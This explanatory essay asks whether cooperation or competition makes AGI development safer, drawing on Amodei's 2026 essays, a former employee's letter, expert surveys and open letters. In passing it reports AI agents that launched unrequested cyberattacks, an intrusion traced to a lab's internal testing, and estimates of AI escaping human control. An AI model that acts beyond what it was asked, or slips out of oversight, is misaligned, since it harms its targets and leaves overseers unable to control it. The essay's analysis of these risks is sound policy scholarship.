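# Cooperation or Competition in AGI Development: What Experts Think and What Their Reasons Are Worth

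## What cooperating and competing over AGI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, mostly American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and many of the people building it think that a carelessly made AGI could escape human control or do great damage in the wrong hands. Experts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether AGI is more likely to be developed safely if companies and states cooperate or compete. In November 2026, two people with inside knowledge of the same company gave nearly opposite answers.

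*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defends a strategy called the "Race to the Top". In this strategy, a careful developer publishes its safety methods and shows that caution can benefit a company, which leads its rivals to match it. Amodei argues that this works better for the company in front because it has more influence over the others, but he concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, though he insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

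Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, sees trying to stay ahead as a large part of the danger. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there and left in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh argues that if you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, and any safety commitment that might threaten its lead becomes easier to drop. Zarkesh adds that this justification depends on the rivals being untrustworthy, which gives staff a motive to keep thinking badly of them. The letter concludes that Anthropic has sped up the race and that its hawkish views of competitors and of China have hampered cooperation.

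Neither Amodei nor Zarkesh has measured anything. Amodei's evidence is mostly about hiring. New recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and those companies then take an interest in it. This mechanism is believable, but Amodei has a large stake in it. Zarkesh points to a change in Anthropic's strategy, from doubting whether to do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without pushing it, to treating faster progress as desirable. That doesn't establish how much faster other developers moved as a result. Both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how much a safety-minded developer may do to protect its position in the meantime and how far it should trust other developers.

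### The terms of the argument

Definitions of AGI vary, so any date or number attached to it depends on the definition used. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains and assesses AI systems with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, scored 57%. It earned full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Models have improved a great deal since, so the total is only of historical interest, but the uneven scores illustrate how a system may far outdo educated people at some tasks and still not qualify as AGI.

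Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out what they call "economy-level" AI, meaning the pooled specialist skills of a whole workforce, so a country could in principle gain a large economic or military advantage from a system that fails their test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a different standard: a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several definitions, including this one, which it faults for being tied to human abilities and ignoring physical tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a claim that AGI had already arrived does not hold for the systems tested in 2025 if the standard is a well-educated adult. Without an agreed definition, there is no agreed way to tell when a race to AGI has been won or when obligations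 under an AGI agreement would begin.

Partly for that reason, people debating this in 2026 often refer to superintelligence or recursive self-improvement instead of AGI. Superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI.

*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer or state to move faster, and to put less effort into safety, because a rival might reach AGI first. *Safety effort* is the time, money and computing power used to make a system safe that could have gone into making it more capable. A *lead* is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. *First-mover advantage* is the extra benefit of reaching AGI before rivals do, which in the extreme case is lasting dominance over them.

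No one knows how large that advantage would be. A developer has reason to accept a high risk of accident for a better chance of winning if the winner takes everything, but very little reason if the runner-up does nearly as well. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of the belief that the first country to achieve AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In *AGI*, a set of slides from 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether an unassailable lead was achievable and whether an AGI race would leave room for many winners, and added, "Beliefs matter." A state that expects a winner-take-all contest will act on that expectation even if it is wrong.

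### Companies and states

In developing AGI, companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, while states compete for military and economic power. Conclusions about one kind of competition don't necessarily apply to the other.

Amodei combines cooperation among American companies with competition against China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek coordination with authoritarian ones, so far as that is possible. Yet he expects the plan to preserve the United States' lead, and in the sequel, published two months later in November, he wants Washington to maintain export controls while it talks to Beijing. The newsletter post *America First* goes further, suggesting that American laboratories could coordinate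 to slow the frontier and still stay ahead. For that to work, openly released models from other countries must depend heavily on American advances, so that the followers slow down when the leaders do. The post describes this idea as speculation.

Some have also defended the reverse combination. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues on a 2019 strategy meeting, cites Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who wanted the two countries to explore cooperation while their companies continued healthy competition. So what an expert means by supporting "cooperation" depends on who is supposed to cooperate with whom.

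### Forms of cooperation

The least demanding form of cooperation is sharing incident reports. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei's essay of that month describes the kind of incident that might be reported, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. Using it would cause the parties some embarrassment and perhaps reveal a few secrets.

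Joint safety research requires closer cooperation, because researchers have to show each other their methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a step toward it. Its priorities include assessing the risk of losing control of a system and building secure facilities for testing. But agreeing on what to study is much easier than studying it together. Duettmann and colleagues recorded a worry that even well-meant technical exchange between China and the United States might have unforeseen uses that harm the other side's security.

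Under common standards, every developer accepts the same tests and safeguards but may still move as fast as it can meet them. However, some forms of coordination between companies are legally awkward, as Amodei says, and need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to letting the industry write the standards. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down.

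A verified slowdown limits the speed of AI development itself and lets each party check that the others comply. Amodei's "pacing" is one example. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators with employee-level access would confirm that they had, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The parties also need something to measure. Zarkesh welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its base models predict text, which might serve as a shared measure, but calls them only a very rough indicator of harm, because later training and safety filters change what a model will do. Any measure will also suit some companies better than others.

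A moratorium stops development above some threshold, either for a fixed period or until the parties meet a condition. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, and he still rejects stopping. A moratorium requires more of the parties than a slowdown does, but it may be easier to police, because a large training run clearly breaches a ban, whereas under a slowdown somebody has to judge whether the run came too soon.

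The fullest form of cooperation is a single joint project in which rivals build AGI together. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides describe the ideal as a safe, controlled, globally cooperative project that the rest of the world trusts to share its benefits. Such a project would end the race, provided everyone capable of competing joined. It would also put the most powerful technology of its time under one management, so a great deal would depend on who ran it.

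### Forms of competition

Open racing is the simplest kind of competition. Karpf thinks it describes the present, in which a handful of companies with few constraints compete for market share and investors' money, and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

A developer or a country can also try to build a lead so that it has time to work on safety. Amodei explained the idea in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months to make its systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. This works only if the lead is longer than the delay and the leader actually stops to do the safety work. Amodei said that the plan might prove futile. He proposed using export controls on chips to create the lead, and Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise treats the democracies'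 advantage in compute, the specialised chips and computing time on which AI runs, as something to defend.

Finally, companies can compete to be seen as the safest, which is called the Race to the Top. This rivalry is supposed to make companies put more effort into safety, because customers and recruits reward it. But if outsiders cannot tell a safe company from one that advertises safety well, competition will reward the advertising. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement of November 2026, accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges. Independent inspection would help outsiders tell the difference, so this kind of competition relies on some of the same tools as a verified slowdown.

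### Desirable, feasible, likely

Experts who argue about cooperation often treat three questions as one: whether it would be good, whether it could be made to work, and whether it will happen. Susan Craw, a professor of AI whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed in 2017, separated the first two. She called safety standards paramount and active cooperation on them all the more important, but expected it to be quite difficult to police. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, separated the first question from the third. Ahead of talks between the United States and China in September 2026, it told readers not to expect a treaty but argued that it would still be foolish not to test the opening.

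Feasibility and desirability are harder to separate in other cases. When Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", he makes two claims that need different evidence. Feasibility depends on things like inspection and the interests of the Chinese government. Desirability depends on what the world would lose by waiting, and on whether anyone can build AGI safely without a pause.

A common argument against regulation in the United States is that if America slows down, China will jump ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was absolutely correct. He may be right, but the argument only covers America slowing down alone, not both countries slowing down together and being able to check on each other. An expert can consistently oppose the first and favour the second.

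Predictions about whether rivals will cooperate can also affect whether they do. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, restraint is a side's best choice only if it expects restraint in return, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If AGI development is a stag hunt, experts who confidently predict that rivals will never cooperate make cooperation a little less likely. Zarkesh makes a similar complaint about Anthropic.

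### How the question arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem to a wide readership in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described how projects that fear being overtaken may skimp on safety, and argued that how much they skimp depends on factors such as the number of competitors and how close the race is. Bostrom expected collaboration to reduce haste and leave more room for safety work. People on both sides have been able to use this account, either to support cooperation or to argue that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful.

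In 2017 a conference at Asilomar, in California, produced 23 principles for AI, and the one on race avoidance holds that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, asked researchers about this principle. They liked it but doubted that it would work in practice. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Patrick Lin, also a philosopher, thought the field would first have to develop a shared research culture, which it lacked. The psychologist Joshua Greene considered cutting corners selfish, arguing that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only for someone who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits. Greene's account does not fit the 2026 dispute very well. The people Zarkesh describes race because they believe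 it is best for everybody, so an appeal to the public good is unlikely to stop them.

By 2019 discussion had turned to practical arrangements. On 20 June 2019 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, gathered people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and various research institutes in San Francisco for a meeting on cooperation over AGI. Participants at its 2018 meeting had recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents. In 2019, Duettmann and colleagues report, participants in a session on China proposed work on accidents, misuse, racing and the sharing of benefits, through partnerships between laboratories, consortia and networks of experts. They found no existing mechanism for coordinating such work between Chinese and foreign developers. Participants in another session warned that merely believing a state was close to a decisive advantage through AGI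 could unsettle nuclear deterrence, even if AGI was far off. At the time AGI was, in Ó hÉigeartaigh's words, a "speculative future prospect" that might at some point seem imminent. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has watched a race to AGI run its course, so nobody is an expert on the whole question. Machine-learning researchers know how hard it is to make a system safe but have no special knowledge of how Beijing would respond to an offer. Security officials and foreign-policy specialists generally know more about Beijing and less about making systems safe. Company executives know the most about what their laboratories are doing and have the most money at stake in the answer. Eminence is a poor guide to expertise here. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI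 Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced on 18 November, include Fields medallists, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal alongside AI researchers. Surveys can establish what each group believes. Judging those beliefs requires examining the arguments behind them, formal models and simulation games, the record of earlier dangerous technologies, and what companies and governments have done when restraint would have meant giving something up.

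## What AI researchers say in surveys and open letters

Few surveys have asked AI researchers whether companies or states should cooperate over AGI. Researchers have said how fast they would like AI to progress, whether they would support a pause, what worries them and which safety practices companies should adopt. Readers have to infer their views on cooperation from those answers, which often depend on how the question was worded.

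The survey that comes closest to addressing the question polled elite Chinese students. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published their views on whether AI can develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They leaned towards thinking that it can't, while about 26% expected AI to develop safely whatever the level of cooperation. People can evidently think cooperation is necessary for safety without expecting AI to cause human extinction, since the same students rated misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, as the least likely of several causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

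### How fast researchers want AI to progress

In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The team, several of whom work at the research group AI Impacts, asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more people wanted to speed up (39%) than to slow down (35%).

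Respondents to the question about the speed of AI progress were told to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally," so they were in effect judging a slowdown that everyone obeys. The usual objection to slowing down, that China or a less careful company would pull ahead, therefore cannot explain why 39% wanted faster progress. Presumably they expected large benefits from AI or thought the dangers were overstated. Some of the 35% who preferred slower progress may still have opposed their own country slowing down alone. The question measures whether researchers would like a joint slowdown, but not whether they think one could work.

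They agreed much more about safety research. About 70% thought society should give it a higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. Since only 35% wanted slower progress, at least half of the people who wanted more safety research apparently did not want AI to slow down. Many researchers seem to have thought that society as a whole could have both caution and speed, though a company in a close race may have to choose between them.

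The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) later surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked in corporate research and just over half were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority a little differently, as people who either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one.

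The difference between these descriptions matters because someone who rejects a pause as unenforceable might support one with reliable inspections, whereas someone who thinks a pause would do harm would not. Counting them together may make opposition to a verified slowdown look larger than it is. The percentage also probably rests on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Nearly all the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety match whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about a third of the sample answered that part.

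Most of these researchers also doubted that the companies' methods would soon produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. It is easier to oppose a pause if you think the danger is remote, and people who held that view in early 2025 may well have changed their minds. Most respondents still favoured some restraint. 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be under public control, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But public control could mean an international body or a national project run from Washington or Beijing, and a national project might make competition between states worse.

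In the report's introduction, Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, writes that companies and countries are competing fiercely to lead in AI, that this may restrict access to research and hamper global governance, and that international cooperation is therefore needed. This is the considered view of an experienced researcher who led a panel of 24 others, but it is separate from the survey, and we can't tell from it how many members agree.

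O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a group at University College London, surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* The 51% of respondents who considered AGI inevitable were significantly more likely than the rest to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of the rest). The respondents with this worry and those who favour speed may be different people within the group. Alternatively, the same people may hold both views, because they see little point in holding back if AGI is coming regardless, and may prefer that people they trust build it first. The survey did not ask for reasons, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also left respondents to decide what AGI meant.

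### What worries them

The London survey is better known for finding that few AI researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. More than twice as many named each of malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

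This result is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues, though the two appear to conflict. Their respondents gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A researcher might put the risk of extinction at one in ten and still be more worried by fake videos in next year's election. Asking respondents for one worry reveals what comes to mind first and leaves out any second worry, however serious.

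The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, explains that it was done by hand, that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and that a larger group than the 3% worried about controlling future AI. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with the 3.4%, these add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, but a broader category of this kind might have topped the list. The survey clearly shows that extinction is not the main concern of most AI researchers, but it is weaker evidence that few of them worry about losing control of advanced AI.

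International competition and conflict came almost last, at 0.2%, or about seven people. This does not show that researchers consider the race harmless, because people asked for a worry tend to name the harm itself, and a race is usually thought of as a cause of harm. A fear that companies would lose control of AI because they were rushing might well have been counted under "alignment and control" or "profit-driven".

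O'Donovan and colleagues sharply criticise the AI Impacts survey. They object that an organisation focused on existential risk asked researchers to forecast the future as if they had privileged knowledge of it, and that asking for a probability of extinction conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Grace and colleagues concede part of this in their paper on the survey. They say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. To address framing effects, they gave random subsets of the sample different versions of many questions.

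Those comparisons show that the London team was right to worry about some of the results. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a gap of about 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% across three wordings. They could still be inaccurate, since people can be consistently wrong about something none of them has studied.

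The objection has much less force against the question about pace, which asked for a preference, not a forecast. Besides extinction, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven other scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, which is also prominent in the London results, was the scenario most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern (86%). Some 73% felt the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. People who want democracies to stay ahead in AI often appeal to that fear, but someone can share it without supporting a race, and the researchers were not asked what should be done about such rulers.

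The London survey also has selection problems. More than nine in ten of those invited never started it, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be representative. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Both large surveys are therefore better evidence about the AI research profession than about the few thousand people who build the most capable systems.

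### People who work on AI safety

Smaller surveys have asked people who work on these risks professionally. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, invited 92 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what the companies should do, and 51 replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report in *New Survey* that every statement but one had majority support. Respondents overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, restricting its use, bringing in outside auditors and having people attack the system to find its weaknesses.

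A company can do all five of these things without its rivals' agreement, so supporting them is not the same as supporting cooperation. But experts' support does suggest that common standards would be one of the easier forms of cooperation to negotiate, because experts already agree on much of the content. According to the full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), respondents from AGI companies agreed with the statements more strongly on average than those from academia or civil society, although the groups did not differ significantly on any single item. So disagreement among these employees doesn't easily explain why the companies haven't adopted every practice. Competitive pressure is a plausible explanation, but it is also much easier to agree with a statement in a survey than to delay a product.

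In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on risks to humanity's survival, chose up to three of fourteen fields that they thought should get more resources. US-China relations was among the most popular choices, along with advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth.

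This is striking because one might expect the group to favour technical work. Many of them seem to think that institutions and diplomacy are now more neglected. But the question was about where extra resources would do most good, and respondents could choose a field because it is important or because it has little money. They did not have to say whether cooperation with China was likely or what better relations should achieve. The list of risks and fields did not include a slowdown, and one respondent who wanted one said it deserved its own category.

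The organisers had also invited people who already took these risks very seriously. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. People with that view have more reason than most to look for a way out of a race, so their priorities can't be taken as those of AI researchers generally.

### What is known about Chinese researchers

Much of the argument over cooperation depends on what people in China want, and the surveys contain little about it. In the London survey, 8% of those who gave a country worked in China, roughly 300 people, but the questionnaire was only in English and the published results do not report their answers separately. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. This is only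 weak evidence of opinion in China, because Asia is much larger than China and many people who graduate in Asia work in the United States.

Distrust may be a greater obstacle to cooperation than disagreement about the technology. In a 2019 survey, machine-learning researchers placed a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, but little in national militaries or Chinese technology companies. Researchers with those views might welcome an international body to oversee AI but doubt that some of its most important members would keep their word.

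Joint statements provide better evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on something specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang and Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research into verification and for states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

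These statements matter because they list things that both sides would forbid, and because a Chinese scientist takes some political risk in signing one. But the organisers selected the signatories for their interest in the subject, and scientists who go to such meetings may not be typical of those in either country. None of the signatories could commit a government.

### Open letters

Open letters attract people who already agree, even though most have no organiser choosing a small group of participants. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, published a letter demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump ally Steve Bannon, former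 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry (Fortune, 2025).

That list of signatories is good evidence that the idea appeals across political lines, but poor evidence of what AI researchers think, since most of the best-known names have no expertise in AI. The statement also left open how to get rival states to comply with a ban, so someone could sign it because they believed a ban was achievable, or simply to register that they thought superintelligence was a bad idea.

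*Pacing the Frontier* differed from other letters because its signatories work for the frontier developers that are racing one another. It appeared on 28 July 2026, after an alarming security incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had detected and contained an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal testing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) attracted 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

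The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They argue that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore want the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

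Some coverage overstated what the employees requested. A CNN report carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they requested preparation of mechanisms for future coordination, not a change of pace now. Employees could sign the letter whether they wanted to slow down tomorrow or thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary, so it would be wrong to count all 1,324 signatories as supporters of a slowdown.

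Even so, the letter is among the most relevant evidence of what people inside the race think. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Employees are well placed to know what pressure they are under, and those of competing companies gave the same account of it under their own names. But the account is also convenient for them, because it blames each company's speed on the others. Signing also demanded little, since the request was addressed to the government and no company had to delay anything as a result.

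John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed in the hope that the statement would help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and wanted laboratories to start designing them voluntarily before the government became involved. If each developer would hold back provided that the others did, learning that a rival's chief scientist is open to the idea makes restraint less risky. An anonymous survey would do less to reduce that risk, because nobody would know which rivals had said yes.

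Open letters show who supports a position but not what everyone else thinks, a serious weakness that surveys at least try to correct. Employees who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* may have opposed any slowdown, thought the request too timid, worried about their careers or never seen it. Support from senior figures may also have made their staff more comfortable signing, or put pressure on them to sign. The November 2026 statement that criticised Anthropic has the same weakness. An anonymous survey of everyone at the frontier developers could do better, especially if it included separate questions on whether they would slow down alone, whether they would slow down if their rivals did, and whether they believed anyone could check that rivals had slowed down.

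## What security and foreign-policy experts say in surveys and forecasts

Whether the United States and China could agree on limits to AI, and would keep to them, depends mostly on governments. In the spring and early summer of 2026, two American think tanks surveyed people who know governments well about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) found that most of the national security practitioners it surveyed wanted arms control for AI-enabled weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that most of the foreign-policy experts it surveyed expected little common governance of AI by 2035. Together these results suggest that experts may well want agreements they don't expect to get, although the two think tanks asked different people about different things.

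### What national security practitioners want

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 111 people gave IST between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and the respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. When asked whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes, 10% said no and 17% were unsure. Most of the remaining 14 people gave qualified support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first.

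This is strong support from a group that one might expect to protect American freedom of action, but it is for limiting weapons, not for slowing AGI development. A treaty on autonomous drones would restrict how armies use AI and leave companies free to train more capable models, so an official could favour the treaty and still want an American company to reach AGI first.

The survey question closest to a slowdown was about the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development. Of the respondents, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% did the same for speed. Only about half as many people put safety ahead of speed as supported arms control. In another question, only 10% wanted to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what most developers mean by AGI, but respondents were choosing where to direct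 effort, not what to forbid.

Practitioners agreed most about rules that would require their own side to give up little. Almost all (96%) thought that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, while 70% supported barring AI from starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states, and 56% supported barring lethal force without human authorisation. The 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons also preferred modest steps for AI in nuclear systems. Among them, 72% supported confidence-building measures, 62% supported prohibitions on specific uses, and 59% wanted to use AI to help verify treaties. Only 26% supported relying on informal norms alone.

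Just over half of the full sample (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to lower the risk. Another 27% were uncertain, and most of the rest said it would depend on things like how each country used AI and which was ahead. People on both sides of the argument over cooperation can use this result, because if AI makes a war more likely, an agreement that prevents one is more valuable, but so is being ahead if the war comes. In the written answers, many respondents saw the main opportunity in preventing a conflict, which one called "orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one", while a vocal minority thought the real advantage lay in American primacy.

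### How much risk they would accept

IST's most widely quoted result compares two answers from each respondent. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also gave the highest probability of catastrophe they thought society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. 35% set this limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one.

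Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, choosing from ranges such as "below 1%". Of these, 45% put their estimate of the risk in a higher range than the highest risk they would accept. For example, they might have estimated 5% or more but accepted less than 1%. Another 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower range for their estimate.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add the 45% and the 16% and correctly report that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. Elsewhere in the report, they write that most experts think the risk exceeds their limit. The data do not show this, because when both answers fall in the same range, the estimate could be slightly above or slightly below the limit. About 25 of the 111 people who took the survey clearly thought the risk was too high.

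Even those 25 may not want the United States to slow down. Someone can find the present risk unacceptable and also believe that American restraint would leave it just as high, with China ahead. The comparison shows that they dislike where AI development is heading, but not which alternative they prefer. About 22 others with the same experience of government thought the risk was no higher than society should accept.

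The survey's median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The web summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) instead describes the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili also said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but a median of 33% does not support that description.

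It is unclear what respondents meant by AI escaping human control. Most put the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 below 10%, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore have expected AI to escape without doing enormous harm, or had fairly minor escapes in mind.

The survey may be biased because its funder and partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI. IST also recruited respondents through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample probably contains too many people who already worried about AI. The funding worries me less because many of the results did not match the funder's views. A large minority of those who answered both questions about risk found it tolerable, and respondents rated international coordination as the least effective way of preventing a catastrophe.

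### What foreign-policy experts expect

The CFR survey, reported in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses, mostly from CFR members. Respondents placed AI governance in 2035 on a scale from 0, where each major country runs its own competing framework, to 100, where all major countries follow common rules with means of enforcement. The average answer was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents chose a number below 50.

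An average of 32 means that experts expect governance to be closer to fragmented than to unified, not that they see a 32% chance of a treaty. Washington and Beijing could make a narrow agreement on the most dangerous systems and the score could still be 30, because Europe, India and everybody else might regulate the rest of AI in their own ways. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these experts don't expect a global regime, but weaker evidence that they rule out the kind of deal that matters most for a race to AGI.

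More respondents named a US-China agreement than any other route as the most likely way to reach a binding multilateral agreement. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* calls such an agreement "a dim prospect", but that is Brandt and Segal's own judgment. Respondents chose the most likely route without saying how likely it was, so even that route may be improbable.

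Over 70% of respondents thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition. The answers about a serious AI accident are more informative. Over 70% thought an accident would also make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. Brandt and Segal's takeaways describe an accident as the most likely trigger for change, but respondents were judging what an accident would do if it happened, not how likely it was. If respondents are right, the best opportunity for an agreement may come only after AI has done serious harm. A war would probably have the opposite effect, since 53% expected a US-China conflict to fragment governance further.

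More surprisingly, 43% thought that a binding treaty would concentrate AI capability in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited how many countries had the weapons. Inspections would be easier with fewer developers. But countries outside the group might see the treaty as a cartel and would then have good reason to undermine it.

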